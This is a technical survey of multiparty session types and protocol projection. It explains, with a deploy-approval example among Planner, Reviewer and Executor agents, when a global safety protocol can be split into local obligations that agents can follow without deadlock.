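# Deriving per-agent constraints from global safety specifications in multi-agent AI systems

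## Global protocols, local obligations and what it means for them to match

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, today often language models with access to tools, that work on a task by sending each other messages. Its designer usually wants the whole group to follow a rule, for instance that nothing goes live before a reviewer approves it. No agent can follow that rule directly, because each agent sees only the messages it sends and receives. Someone has to turn it into separate obligations for each agent, so that the group behaves as intended when every agent meets its own. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for ordinary networked programs since the 1990s, and in 2025 and 2026 some began to apply the results to agents built on language models.

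### A protocol for three agents

Three agents maintain a web service. Planner decides whether to deploy a new version or roll back to the old one, Reviewer has to approve the decision, and Executor carries it out. Planner tells Executor "deploy" or "rollback" and then sends Reviewer the same message. Reviewer sends Executor the matching approval.

Planner, Reviewer and Executor are roles: named places in the protocol, each of which one agent, program or person fills. A global protocol describes all messages among all roles, from the viewpoint of an observer who sees everything. Li, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Complete Multiparty Session Type Projection with Automata*, write p→q:m when role p sends message m to role q. A dot means "and then", a plus sign separates the branches of a choice, and 0 marks the end. In this notation the approval protocol takes two lines:

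```
  Planner→Executor: deploy.    Planner→Reviewer: deploy.    Reviewer→Executor: approve-deploy.    0
+ Planner→Executor: rollback.  Planner→Reviewer: rollback.  Reviewer→Executor: approve-rollback.  0
```

A single role makes each choice, so all branches must open with a message from the same sender, and no two may open with the same message to the same receiver. Here the choice is Planner's. For repetition, μt marks a place in the text and a later t jumps back to it. If Planner may go on deploying until the first rollback, the protocol becomes:

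```
μt. (  Planner→Executor: deploy.    Planner→Reviewer: deploy.    Reviewer→Executor: approve-deploy.    t
     + Planner→Executor: rollback.  Planner→Reviewer: rollback.  Reviewer→Executor: approve-rollback.  0 )
```

At least one message has to stand between μt and t, since otherwise the loop could turn forever with nothing happening.

### One exchange, two events

The arrow hides a delay. Planner sends its message and moves on, and the message waits until Executor gets round to reading it. The standard model has a FIFO channel ("first in, first out") from every role to every other: a queue of unlimited length that hands messages over in the order in which the sender put them in. Three roles have six such channels, and the approval protocol uses three of them. The exchange Planner→Executor: deploy therefore splits into two events:

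```
Planner ▷ Executor!deploy     Planner puts "deploy" into the channel to Executor
Executor ◁ Planner?deploy     Executor takes "deploy" out of that channel, possibly much later
```

When exchanges are split like this, the order in which the protocol is written only partly determines the order in which its actions happen. *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, 2008) deliberately requires only that each participant perform its own actions in the written order and that each message be sent before it is received. It fixes no other order, because messages on different channels may arrive in any order and no participant can prevent that.

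The protocol only partly fixes the order of events in the deploy branch. Five of the six events must occur in this order: Planner sends to Executor, Planner sends to Reviewer, Reviewer reads, Reviewer approves, Executor reads the approval. The sixth event, Executor reading "deploy", can occur at any of four points in that sequence, because it must come after Planner's first message and before Executor reads the approval. This one line of protocol text therefore describes four executions, and the two-line protocol describes eight.

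In one of the four orderings, Reviewer approves the deployment before Executor has read the message announcing it. This is harmless because the approval waits in its own channel. *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (Stutz and D'Osualdo, 2025) defines a protocol so that accepting one ordering requires accepting every other ordering that scheduling and network delay could produce from it. In the looping version, reading can lag behind sending without limit, so Planner could send a hundred deploy messages before Reviewer reads the first.

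### The three local protocols

A local protocol sets out what one role must or may send and receive, using only events that this role can see. For the approval protocol one can write the local protocols by hand, by keeping a role's own events and striking out the rest:

```
Planner     Planner▷Executor!deploy.    Planner▷Reviewer!deploy.    0
          + Planner▷Executor!rollback.  Planner▷Reviewer!rollback.  0

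Reviewer    Reviewer◁Planner?deploy.    Reviewer▷Executor!approve-deploy.    0
          + Reviewer◁Planner?rollback.  Reviewer▷Executor!approve-rollback.  0

Executor    Executor◁Planner?deploy.    Executor◁Reviewer?approve-deploy.    0
          + Executor◁Planner?rollback.  Executor◁Reviewer?approve-rollback.  0
```

What the plus sign means in practice depends on the role. Planner chooses a branch freely, while Reviewer and Executor learn which branch they are in from the message they receive. Without Planner's message to Reviewer, Reviewer would have to guess which approval to send.

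Sometimes the sender of a role's next message is not fixed in advance. In an example from Stutz and D'Osualdo, an arbiter a makes either p or q the leader, and the winner informs the loser: (a→p:sel. p→q:win) + (a→q:sel. q→p:win). The local protocol for p is (p◁a?sel. p▷q!win) + p◁q?win, so p waits on two channels. If the arbiter's message arrives, p tells q that it has won. If q's message arrives, p has lost and its protocol ends.

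### When the parts match the whole

To define exactly when the three hand-written protocols together match the global one, Li and colleagues treat local protocols as communicating state machines. Each role has a finite state machine, whose steps are that role's sends and receives, and a FIFO channel to each other role. A configuration lists the current state of every machine and the contents of every channel. At the start, each machine is in its initial state and all channels are empty. A machine can always carry out a send that its current state allows, which adds the message to the end of the channel. It can carry out a receive only if the right message is at the front of the channel.

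The system has finished when every machine is in a final state and every channel is empty. A deadlock is a configuration in which the system has not finished but no machine can take a step. An execution is complete if it reaches a finished configuration or runs forever.

Write L(G) for the set of executions that a global protocol G describes, reorderings included, and L(A) for the set of complete executions of a system of machines A. Then G is implementable if some system A meets two conditions:

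1. Protocol fidelity: L(A) = L(G). The machines produce all the executions in the global protocol and no others.
2. Deadlock freedom: A cannot reach a deadlock from its initial configuration.

The three local protocols above meet both. Planner never waits. Reviewer waits only for a message that Planner always sends. Executor waits for Planner and then for Reviewer, whose approval always fits because Planner sends Reviewer and Executor the same word. The complete executions are the eight described earlier.

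Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose three agents never send anything and their initial states already count as final. They cannot deadlock, because they start out finished, and they satisfy every prohibition, including the one on deploying without approval, because they do nothing. But they violate fidelity, because their only execution is the empty one and all eight of the protocol's executions are missing.

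Suppose that Reviewer, on reading "deploy", sometimes approves and sometimes stops responding permanently in a state that is not final. In the second case, every message so far was correct, but Executor waits forever. Fidelity does not rule this out, because L(A) contains only complete executions. The stuck run never becomes one, so L(A) is still the same set of eight. Fidelity does not rule out every wrong approval either. If Reviewer sometimes answers "deploy" with "approve-rollback", Executor has no step that accepts it, so the run halts and L(A) is again unchanged. Deadlock freedom therefore has to be a separate condition. Other authors use "realisable" to mean implementable, and Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis, in *Realizability and Verification of MSC Graphs*, distinguish a weak version, which tolerates deadlocks, from a safe version, which does not.

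### Projectable by a procedure, or implementable at all

Writing local protocols by hand is laborious for large systems. A projection is a procedure that computes each role's local protocol from the global one. A global protocol is projectable with respect to that procedure if the procedure succeeds on it. It is implementable if suitable local protocols exist, whether or not a given procedure can find them.

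The approval protocol falls into this gap, because the projection that Honda and colleagues defined in 2008 rejects it even though three good local protocols for it are written out above. That projection works through the global text step by step. At a choice, the sender gets a set of messages to choose from and the receiver gets a set of messages to accept. Any other role must behave identically in every branch, or its projection is undefined. The opening choice in the approval protocol passes between Planner and Executor, so Reviewer would have to behave identically in both branches. But Reviewer reads "deploy" and approves a deployment in one, and reads "rollback" and approves a rollback in the other. Swapping the order of Planner's two messages would not help, because Executor would then be outside the choice and its branches also differ.

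Castro-Perez, Ferreira and Jongmans (2025), in *A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types (with Appendix)*, describe the same failure for three roles that pass a number round a ring, where the last role could recognise the branch from the label on the message it receives. Many later papers use a more permissive projection that takes such labels into account and accepts both the ring and the approval protocol unchanged.

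Permissive procedures also reject some implementable protocols. Li and colleagues give an example that common procedures reject as written, though most accept it once the author writes out the first round of a loop in full, which does not change the executions it describes. In another of their examples, a role can identify the branch only from whether it has received an odd or even number of messages. Rewriting the loop does not help here, because the correct local protocol moves back and forth between branches that the global text keeps separate.

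A failed projection may therefore mean only that the procedure was too weak. If a protocol is not implementable, no procedure can project it, and the designer has to change the protocol. The literature does not consistently distinguish "projectable" from "implementable". Stutz and D'Osualdo, for example, use "projectable" for what this section calls "implementable".

### Safety properties

Designers often begin with a single rule, before they have a complete protocol. A typical rule is "Executor never starts a deployment before it has received Reviewer's approval". This is a safety property, which Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, describe informally as requiring that some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the formal definition. Let L be the set of executions that satisfy the rule. The rule is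 a safety property if every execution σ outside L has a finite beginning, σ[1..k], such that σ[1..k] followed by any continuation is still outside L.

To apply this to the deployment rule, we add the start of the deployment to Executor's local protocol, as an event after the approval. An execution breaks the rule as soon as this event occurs without Executor having received "approve-deploy", and nothing later can undo the violation. By contrast, "every request from Planner eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. No finite record can refute it, because the answer might still come. The Reviewer that stops replying violates this property without breaking the deployment rule.

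Safety properties give a second reason for requiring both conditions of implementability, fidelity and deadlock freedom. Suppose every execution in the global protocol obeys the deployment rule and the machines satisfy both conditions. Without deadlocks, any partial run can be completed, and fidelity ensures that the complete run is an execution in the global protocol. So no partial run can breach the rule. If deadlocks are possible, this argument fails, because a system could deploy without approval and then get stuck before completing the run, so the breach would not appear in L(A).

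### Where the ideas come from

Telecommunications engineers were drawing global protocols long before anyone tried to project them. A message sequence chart has one vertical line per role and an arrow per message. According to SDL Forum's *History of SDL and MSC*, Ekkart Rudolph of Siemens proposed the charts as a standard in 1989, and they became a separate standard in 1992. The version now in force is the International Telecommunication Union's Recommendation Z.120 (ITU, 2011). Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis, in *Inference of Message Sequence Charts*, first presented in 2000, asked when a set of charts has an implementation that produces those charts and no others. Programming-language researchers came to the problem separately. In the 1990s Kohei Honda and colleagues developed session types for conversations between two parties, in which each party's type has a send wherever the other's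 has a receive. With three parties, the types no longer mirror each other in this way. Meanwhile, W3C's *Web Services Choreography Description Language Version 1.0* (2005) was intended to describe collaborations between web services "from a global viewpoint". Honda and colleagues, who had worked with that W3C group as invited experts, adopted its global viewpoint in developing the multiparty session type, a global protocol written as a type and projected to check each participant's program. Carbone and Montesi (2013), in *Deadlock-freedom-by-design*, moved from types to whole programs, using one global text, called a choreography, to generate each participant's code.

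The work on language-model agents is recent. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, base ZipperGen, a tool for programming groups of such agents, on the telecommunications charts. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses language models to write part of the protocol. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, identifies the main obstacle to applying session types directly to language-model agents, which is that session types assume every party is a program that can be type-checked, and a language model is not.

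Researchers currently disagree about how best to obtain local obligations, and their proposals amount to five views:

1. Let designers write the global protocol freely, and have an algorithm either compute the local protocols or show that none exist.
2. Restrict the language in which designers write global protocols, and add messages where needed, so that projection always succeeds.
3. Start from the agents' local protocols, with no global protocol at all, and check by computer that they work together.
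4. State for each action what information an agent must hold before taking it, and leave the order of messages open.
5. Assume that agents will sometimes depart from their local protocols, and have software block the forbidden steps while the system runs.

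## Why some global protocols cannot be divided among agents

Global protocols that no set of agents can follow are a problem for all five views. Usually, the cause is that some role has to act on a choice it cannot see. Deleting a single message from the approval protocol is enough to create this problem.

### A role must send without knowing the choice

Suppose a designer decides that Planner's message to Reviewer is redundant, since Executor learns the decision anyway, and removes it:

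```
  Planner→Executor: deploy.    Reviewer→Executor: approve-deploy.    0
+ Planner→Executor: rollback.  Reviewer→Executor: approve-rollback.  0
```

To an observer who sees everything this looks fine, because every decision still has its matching approval. But Reviewer now receives nothing at all. Its local protocol is a bare choice between two sends, and nothing Reviewer can see favours either of them. So this run is possible:

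```
Planner ▷ Executor!deploy               Planner chooses to deploy and finishes
Executor ◁ Planner?deploy               Executor now waits for "approve-deploy"
Reviewer ▷ Executor!approve-rollback    Reviewer guesses wrong and finishes
```

The system deadlocks because Executor cannot accept the message at the front of Reviewer's channel and the other two roles have nothing left to do.

Changing how Reviewer behaves cannot solve the problem. Fidelity requires the machines to produce both branches, so Reviewer must be able to send either approval as its first step. A send never has to wait, so either approval can follow either decision. If Executor accepted "approve-rollback" after "deploy", the run would complete, but it would break fidelity because the global protocol does not contain that execution. If Reviewer always approved deployments, the run would get stuck whenever Planner chose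 a rollback. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same protocol, using shorter names, as the type G_s: p→q:o. r→q:o. 0 + p→q:m. r→q:m. 0.

One repair is to restore the deleted message. Either Planner or Executor could tell Reviewer the decision, as long as the message arrives before Reviewer has to send. Some protocol languages add such control messages automatically.

The other repair removes Reviewer's need to know. In the variant G_s', Reviewer sends the same word in both branches:

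```
  Planner→Executor: deploy.    Reviewer→Executor: approved.  0
+ Planner→Executor: rollback.  Reviewer→Executor: approved.  0
```

This protocol is implementable and needs no extra message, but implementability only guarantees that the agents can carry out what the designer wrote. The protocol is a poor safeguard because Reviewer can send "approved" before Planner has decided anything. Executor still never deploys without an approval, so the safety property from the previous section holds in every execution, but the approval no longer refers to any particular decision.

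Sometimes a role does not even know whether to send or to wait. An example from Li and colleagues, with the names changed, goes like this:

```
  Planner→Executor: deploy.    Executor→Reviewer: report.  0
+ Planner→Executor: rollback.  Reviewer→Executor: report.  0
```

Reviewer must be able to start either way. If Planner chooses "deploy" and Reviewer sends a report anyway, the two reports cross and neither role ever reads the report it receives. Li and colleagues rule out both kinds of failure with a condition on sends called Send Validity.

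### A role cannot tell the branches apart by what it receives

A role that only receives can fail too. Suppose Executor always gets the word "go" from both other roles, and has to work out from the order whether to deploy or roll back:

```
  Planner→Reviewer: deploy.    Reviewer→Executor: go.  Planner→Executor: go.   0
+ Planner→Reviewer: rollback.  Planner→Executor: go.   Reviewer→Executor: go.  0
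```

This is G_r from the same paper, again with the names changed. In the deploy branch Executor should read Reviewer's message first, but nothing makes Planner wait for Reviewer before sending its own. The messages travel in separate channels, so both can be waiting when Executor looks:

```
Planner ▷ Reviewer!deploy
Reviewer ◁ Planner?deploy
Reviewer ▷ Executor!go
Planner ▷ Executor!go
Executor ◁ Planner?go       Executor reads these two
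Executor ◁ Reviewer?go      in the order for a rollback
```

Planner chose to deploy, but Executor has seen exactly what it would see in a rollback. All three roles finish and every channel is empty, so a test that checked only for stuck agents would pass the system. The run violates only fidelity, because the global protocol fixes the order of each role's own events and Executor's events followed the order of the rollback branch. A stricter Executor cannot avoid the problem, because it must be able to start with either message to take part in both branches, and here both are available.

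The type G_r' repairs this by making one sender wait:

```
  Planner→Reviewer: deploy.    Reviewer→Executor: go.  Executor→Planner: ok.   Planner→Executor: go.   0
+ Planner→Reviewer: rollback.  Planner→Executor: go.   Executor→Reviewer: ok.  Reviewer→Executor: go.  0
```

In the deploy branch, Planner now waits to send its "go" until Executor has answered Reviewer's. In the rollback branch, Reviewer waits until Executor has answered Planner's. The other channel is therefore empty when Executor reads its first "go", and Executor can tell the branch from the sender. This adds one message per branch and some waiting. Li and colleagues use a second condition, Receive Validity, to detect protocols in which one message can overtake another, as could happen here before the change.

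### When the answer depends on the network

Using different words in different branches can also tell a receiver which branch it is in. Whether that is enough depends on how the network stores messages. Li and Wies (2026), in *Implementability of Global Distributed Protocols modulo Network Architectures*, show this with a task scheduler. Scheduler gives a whole task to Worker 1, a whole task to Worker 2, or half to each. Worker 2 always does its work at once and reports back. Worker 1 can do the same, or pass some or all of its work to Worker 2. Two of the possible runs begin like this:

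```
Run A   Scheduler→Worker1: full.  Worker1→Worker2: half.
Run B   Scheduler→Worker1: half.  Scheduler→Worker2: half.  Worker1→Worker2: half.
```

In run B, Scheduler's message to Worker 2 may arrive after Worker 1's. Until it does, Worker 2 has received only a "half" from Worker 1, exactly as in run A. In run A it should now report to Scheduler, but in run B it should first wait for Scheduler's half. If it waits, run A deadlocks, and if it reports, run B violates the protocol. Switching to a different asynchronous network does not help, because the two messages to Worker 2 come from different senders that don't wait for each other, so they can arrive in either order.

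Li and Wies first change the wording, so that Worker 1 sends "delegate" in run A and "half" only in run B. This works if each pair of agents has a separate queue, because Worker 2 waits until it finds either "half" from Scheduler or "delegate" from Worker 1, and these two messages never occur in the same run. If Worker 1's "half" arrives early in run B, it stays in its own queue until Worker 2 needs it.

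The repair fails if each agent has a mailbox, a single queue for all its incoming messages. Li and Wies name Erlang and Go as languages with this kind of communication, and an agent that works through one inbox in order of arrival has the same problem. Worker 1's "half" can arrive before Scheduler's, and Worker 2 then cannot reach the message it has to read first. Worker 2 can now tell from the word "half" that this is run B, but the messages are in the wrong order. A second repair fixes the order by having Scheduler send Worker 1 "done" after sending Worker 2 its half, and having Worker 1 wait for "done" before delegating. If the mailbox is an unordered collection from which the receiver can pick any message, the new wording is enough without the "done" message.

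Even a protocol without any choice can fail when each agent receives all its messages through a single mailbox. In `p1→q:m. p2→q:m`, q must receive the message from p1 first, but the message from p2 may arrive earlier and block it.

The original approval protocol, in which Planner sends a message to Reviewer, also depends on how the network delivers messages. The version without a loop works with mailboxes, because Planner writes to Executor before it writes to Reviewer, so "deploy" is always in Executor's mailbox before the approval. If Planner wrote to Reviewer first, the approval could reach Executor before the decision. The looping version fails with mailboxes because Planner can announce a second deployment before Reviewer has approved the first, and the second announcement then blocks the first approval. It also fails with unordered delivery, because Executor could pick up a "rollback"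 while an earlier "deploy" is still waiting.

Such failures are common. Li and Wies ran their checker on 16 protocols from the papers on two earlier tools. All 16 are implementable with one FIFO channel in each direction between every two agents. Five fail with mailboxes. Ten fail with unordered delivery, and the checker timed out on another. Three of the five that fail with mailboxes work with unordered delivery, so neither network is harder for every protocol. Whether a protocol is implementable therefore depends on the network. From here on, "implementable" again means implementable with FIFO channels between every two agents.

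### How classical projection works

Every protocol rejected so far was impossible to follow on its network. Classical projection, a family of procedures that grew out of work by Honda and colleagues, also rejects some protocols that agents could follow. *Asynchronous Multiparty Session Type Implementability is Decidable* (Stutz, 2023) presents the variants of classical projection side by side.

Classical projection goes through the global text once for each role, here called r. Take a choice in which p sends q either m1, after which the protocol continues as G1, or m2, after which it continues as G2. What r gets depends on its part in the exchange:

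```
r is the sender p      r▷q!m1. (G1 for r)  +  r▷q!m2. (G2 for r)
r is the receiver q    r◁p?m1. (G1 for r)  +  r◁p?m2. (G2 for r)
r is neither           merge( G1 for r , G2 for r )
```

An exchange without alternatives is a choice with one branch, so it disappears for a role r that takes no part in it. Loops and endings carry over, except that a loop in which r does nothing also disappears.

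All the difficulty is in the merge. A role outside the exchange did not see the choice, yet it needs one local protocol that is right in both branches. Stutz describes the merge operators in the literature by which of three rules they include:

1. Two identical local protocols merge into one.
2. Two local protocols that both start by receiving from the same sender merge into one that accepts the messages of both. Where a message occurs in both, what follows it must merge in turn.
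3. Two local protocols that both start with a loop merge into one loop, if the bodies of the loops merge.

If no rule applies, the merge is undefined and the projection fails. Honda and colleagues' 2008 projection uses plain merge, which has only the rule for identical protocols. Many later papers use full merge, which has all three rules.

In the original approval protocol, erasing everything that Reviewer does not see leaves these two pieces:

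```
Reviewer◁Planner?deploy.    Reviewer▷Executor!approve-deploy.    0
Reviewer◁Planner?rollback.  Reviewer▷Executor!approve-rollback.  0
```

Plain merge fails on these pieces, so the 2008 projection does too. Full merge can join them with a plus sign because both start with a message from Planner, and the result is the local protocol we wrote by hand in the previous section. Without Planner's message to Reviewer, the pieces would be two different sends. No rule combines those, because Reviewer would have to guess which branch it was in, with no incoming message to tell it. If Reviewer sent "approved" in both branches, the pieces would be identical and even plain merge would succeed.

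The rule for loops matters when each branch contains its own. In an example from Stutz, with the messages renamed, p tells q which of two loops to run, and q then sends r a series of messages. Erasure leaves r with these two pieces, which full merge combines into the third line:

```
μt1. ( r◁q?left.  t1  +  r◁q?stop. 0 )
μt2. ( r◁q?right. t2  +  r◁q?stop. 0 )

μt1. ( r◁q?left.  t1  +  r◁q?right. t1  +  r◁q?stop. 0 )
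```

The merged protocol would let r accept both "left" and "right" in the same run, but this is harmless because q keeps to one of them.

Merging is popular because it is fast, with a running time that is mostly linear in the size of the protocol, according to Stutz. However, Stutz reports that Scalas and Yoshida found flaws in several published versions of projection with full merge, and therefore uses a version whose correctness follows from a later proof. According to *Mechanising Multiparty Session Types* (2023), computable projections in the literature are either unsound or too restrictive when protocols have loops and branches.

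### Protocols that merging rejects and agents could follow

Suppose rollbacks need no approval. Planner sends them to Executor directly, while deployments go through Reviewer:

```
  Planner→Reviewer: rollback.  Planner→Executor: rollback.  0
+ Planner→Reviewer: deploy.    Reviewer→Executor: deploy.   0
```

Executor can wait for whichever message comes, but full merge still rejects the protocol because Executor's two pieces start with messages from different senders. The restriction guards against what can go wrong when a role listens to two senders at once, as in G_r, but here only one of them sends a message in any run. In 2021, Majumdar and colleagues published a projection that lifts the restriction by working out which messages could be waiting at the same time. It accepts this protocol but still has the other weaknesses of merging.

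One of those weaknesses is that the result depends on how the author writes a loop. In the type G_fold, one of two examples from Li and colleagues that the previous section described in words, p opens by sending q either o or m. Only m gets passed on to r:

```
  p→q:o.         μt1. ( p→q:o. q→r:o. t1  +  p→q:b. q→r:b. 0 )
+ p→q:m. q→r:m.  μt2. ( p→q:o. q→r:o. t2  +  p→q:b. q→r:b. 0 )
```

For r this is easy. If the first message is m, it is in the lower branch, and otherwise in the upper one. After erasure, however, r's upper piece starts with a loop and its lower piece with a receive, and no rule merges a loop with a receive. Writing out the first round of the upper loop turns the upper piece into

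```
r◁q?b. 0  +  r◁q?o. μt1. ( r◁q?o. t1  +  r◁q?b. 0 )
```

which starts with receives from q, just like the lower piece, so the two merge.

The other example is the odd-even protocol, where unrolling does not help. Here p again opens with o or m, and then sends q any number of further o messages. For each of these, q sends r two. At the end r has to tell p which message p opened with:

```
  p→q:o. q→r:o.  μt1. ( p→q:o. q→r:o. q→r:o. t1  +  p→q:b. q→r:b. r→p:o. 0 )
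+ p→q:m.         μt2. ( p→q:o. q→r:o. q→r:o. t2  +  p→q:b. q→r:b. r→p:m. 0 )
```

Nobody tells r directly. But q forwards an opening o once and an opening m not at all, so by the time b arrives, r has received an odd number of o messages in the upper branch and an even number in the lower one. A local protocol with two states is enough, starting in "even":

```
even:  r◁q?o. odd   +  r◁q?b. r▷p!m. 0
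odd:   r◁q?o. even  +  r◁q?b. r▷p!o. 0
```

Merging cannot find r's two-state protocol because, as Stutz points out, it can only combine existing states and cannot add new backward jumps. At first, r's upper piece starts with a receive and its lower piece with a loop, so we unroll the lower loop. Both pieces can now receive an o, which leaves a loop above and a receive below. We then unroll the upper loop and let both pieces receive another o. This leaves a receive above and a loop below, the same two pieces we started with, so the unrolling could go on forever. The two-state protocol avoids this by jumping back when the pieces repeat.

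Counting odd and even messages may look contrived, but the same weakness affects an ordinary purchase. In one of Stutz's examples, buyer a asks seller s for the price of one item after another, and consults a second buyer, b, about sharing the cost. If they agree, a tells the seller "buy". In the usual version a otherwise tells the seller "no". Stutz leaves out the "no" messages, and the seller can still follow:

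```
μt1. (  s◁a?query. μt2. s▷a!price. (  s◁a?buy.   t1
                                    + s◁a?query. t2
                                    + s◁a?done.  0 )
      + s◁a?done. 0 )
```

A new query after a price means the buyers did not want the last item. All the merge operators above reject this protocol, because they would have to merge "receive buy" with a jump back to the start of the loop.

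A designer who met this rejection would probably put the "no" messages back. The tool would then accept the protocol, even though the seller never needed those messages. In the broken approval protocol, by contrast, Reviewer did lack information. A tool's rejection therefore does not prove that no agents could carry out the protocol. To prove that, one must produce a bad run, such as the one in which Reviewer approves a rollback while Executor waits to deploy, and show that any agents capable of the protocol's executions are also capable of that run. A failed merge shows only that the tool has no rule for combining two pieces of a local protocol.

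## First view: decide by algorithm whether a protocol can be divided

When a merge fails, the designer cannot tell whether the protocol or the tool is at fault. Supporters of the first view think designers should write the protocol they want, and a procedure should then either return correct local protocols or show a run that goes wrong. A rejection would then always mean the protocol is flawed. Designers would not have to put back "no" messages that the seller does not need, or write out the first round of a loop, to satisfy a tool.

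Designers also have a reason to start from the global protocol rather than from the agents. If they program the agents first, no algorithm can determine in general what the group will do. Stutz and D'Osualdo point out that unlimited message delays make every non-trivial property of the group's behaviour undecidable, even if each agent is a finite state machine. A global protocol records what the designer intended, so a procedure can check the agents against it.

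In 2023, Li and colleagues presented subset projection, the first practical procedure of this kind. Classical projection checks for problems while it builds the local protocols, whereas subset projection first builds a candidate for each role, using a method that always produces one, and then checks whether the candidates work together.

### Building a candidate for each role

The global protocol first becomes a state machine with one state for each place in the text. The broken approval protocol, in which Planner no longer writes to Reviewer, has four states. State 1 is the start and state 4 the end:

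```
1 → 2   Planner→Executor: deploy
1 → 3   Planner→Executor: rollback
2 → 4   Reviewer→Executor: approve-deploy
3 → 4   Reviewer→Executor: approve-rollback
```

The next step is erasure. For one role at a time, it keeps that role's half of each exchange and replaces every exchange between other roles with ε, a silent step. For Reviewer this gives:

```
1 → 2   ε
1 → 3   ε
2 → 4   Reviewer▷Executor!approve-deploy
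3 → 4   Reviewer▷Executor!approve-rollback
```

Because of the silent steps, Reviewer cannot know whether the protocol is in state 1, 2 or 3. The subset construction, a textbook method for state machines, turns this uncertainty into part of the local protocol by treating states that the role cannot tell apart as a single state. It starts with the initial state and everything reachable from it by silent steps. For each event that the role could perform from some member of the set, it then collects all the states to which that event could lead, again including silent steps. It repeats this until no new sets appear. Reviewer's candidate has two sets:

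```
{1,2,3} → {4}   Reviewer▷Executor!approve-deploy
{1,2,3} → {4}   Reviewer▷Executor!approve-rollback
```

In the original protocol, Reviewer also starts with several possible states, but reading "deploy" leaves only the one in which it has to send "approve-deploy".

The construction handles the odd-even protocol without special treatment. After the first o, role r may be at the start of the upper loop or halfway through a round of the lower one. After the second o, it may be halfway through a round of the upper loop or at the start of the lower one. A third o leads back to the set of positions possible after the first, which gives the backward jump that no merge operator can add.

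Some candidates do not fit the usual notation for local protocols. Suppose Planner either tells Reviewer "no change", which ends the protocol, or tells Reviewer "deploy" and then tells Executor the same. Executor must be able to finish without receiving anything, but also to receive a "deploy" if one arrives. Session types cannot express this, because they mark an end only with 0, and nothing can follow 0. A state machine can express it with a final state that has a step leading out of it.

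### Two checks on the candidates

The check on sends uses the origins of a step. If a role's candidate has a step from set s to set s′ with event x, then orig(s –x→ s′) contains those members of s from which the role can perform x, possibly after silent steps. The candidate satisfies Send Validity if

```
for every step s –x→ s′ in which x is a send:   orig(s –x→ s′) = s
```

A role may send a message only if that message would be right in every situation the role cannot tell apart from the actual one.

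In the broken approval protocol, Reviewer can send "approve-deploy" from state 2, and from state 1 after a silent step, but not from state 3. The check fails because the origins are {1,2}, which leaves out one state of the set {1,2,3}. It also fails for "approve-rollback", whose origins are {1,3}. If Reviewer sent "approved" in both branches, all three states would be origins and the check would succeed.

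Send Validity also implies that no role is ever in a state where it could either send or receive. Li and colleagues were the first to prove that agents never need such a state to implement a global protocol of this kind.

Receives need a different check because a message can arrive early. Let M(G₂) be the set of messages that could reach the front of their channels if the protocol continued from place G₂ while role p, whose candidate is under examination, did nothing. To compute M(G₂), the procedure reads through the rest of the protocol, keeping a list of blocked roles that starts with only p. When an unblocked role sends a message, the procedure adds the message to M(G₂) unless another message is ahead of it in the same channel. When a blocked role is supposed to send a message, the message cannot come, so the procedure adds the receiver to the list. The procedure only has to unroll each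 loop once.

Write dest(s –x→ s′) for the members of s′ that the role can reach from s by x. The candidate for p satisfies Receive Validity if

```
for every two steps  s –p◁q₁?m₁→ s₁  and  s –p◁q₂?m₂→ s₂  with q₁ ≠ q₂,
and every G₂ in dest(s –p◁q₂?m₂→ s₂):     q₁▷p!m₁ is not in M(G₂)
```

When a role can receive from either of two senders, it uses which one sent first to determine where it is in the protocol. Receive Validity ensures that the other sender's message cannot already be waiting.

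The broken approval protocol satisfies this condition because Planner and Reviewer receive nothing, and Executor never has to choose between two senders. The fault therefore lies in what Reviewer sends.

The protocol in which Executor receives "go" from both other roles fails the check. Once Executor has read Reviewer's "go" in the deploy branch, only `Planner→Executor: go` remains. Planner is not blocked, so its message may already be available. In the repaired version, `Executor→Planner: ok` remains, followed by `Planner→Executor: go`. Executor is blocked, so Planner never gets its "ok" and is blocked too. No message is available, so the check succeeds.

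### Why the checks suffice, and why they are necessary

The candidates can always perform every execution in the global protocol, whether or not they pass the checks, because erasure and the subset construction never discard anything a role does. The danger is that they may also perform executions outside it.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues follow what each role still considers possible. For a partial execution w, let R_p(w) be the set of complete runs of the global state machine that fit everything role p has sent and received so far. Let I(w) be the overlap of these sets:

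```
I(w) = the runs that belong to R_p(w) for every role p
```

If both checks succeed, the overlap I(w) is never empty. The proof goes event by event. At the start, every role considers every run possible, so the overlap contains all of them. Receiving a message leaves the overlap unchanged, because Receive Validity ensures that the receiver rules out only runs that the sender had already ruled out. Sending a message can shrink the overlap but cannot empty it. For any run in the overlap, Send Validity allows the message at the point where the sender is about to act, so some run begins in the same way, continues with this message and still fits what all the other roles have seen.

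As long as the overlap contains a run, everything the agents have done so far belongs to an execution of the protocol. If that run is not finished, some role can carry out the run's next event, so the agents cannot be stuck. In the broken approval protocol, the overlap becomes empty when Planner sends "deploy" and Reviewer sends "approve-rollback", because only the deploy run fits what Planner has done and only the rollback run fits what Reviewer has done.

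The completeness proof shows that if the candidate local protocols fail, no others can succeed. If Send Validity fails, the set contains a place from which the role must not send some message x, although x is right elsewhere in the set. Li and colleagues take a run that leads to the bad place and let the role send x. Any other agents that can perform all the protocol's executions can do the same, because the role cannot tell the bad place from one where x is right, and a send never has to wait. No run of the protocol fits the result. If the agents cannot deadlock, they go on to complete an execution that the protocol does not contain. For the broken approval protocol, this procedure finds the three-event run from the previous section, in which Reviewer approves a rollback after Planner has chosen to deploy.

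If Receive Validity fails, the proof starts from a run with both messages and moves the second send earlier until both messages are waiting at once. The role can then read the wrong one.

So a question about all possible agents becomes a question about a single set of candidates. If they fail, nothing else will work.

### How the procedure performed

Li and colleagues implemented the core of the procedure in about 700 lines of Python. They tested it on protocols from seven earlier sources and on their own examples, and the procedure projected every implementable one. Most took less than a millisecond. The slowest, a logging protocol with 13 roles, took 71.5 milliseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds for the incomplete projection by Majumdar and colleagues. But the new procedure projected four implementable protocols that the older one could not, including the odd-even protocol and G_fold.

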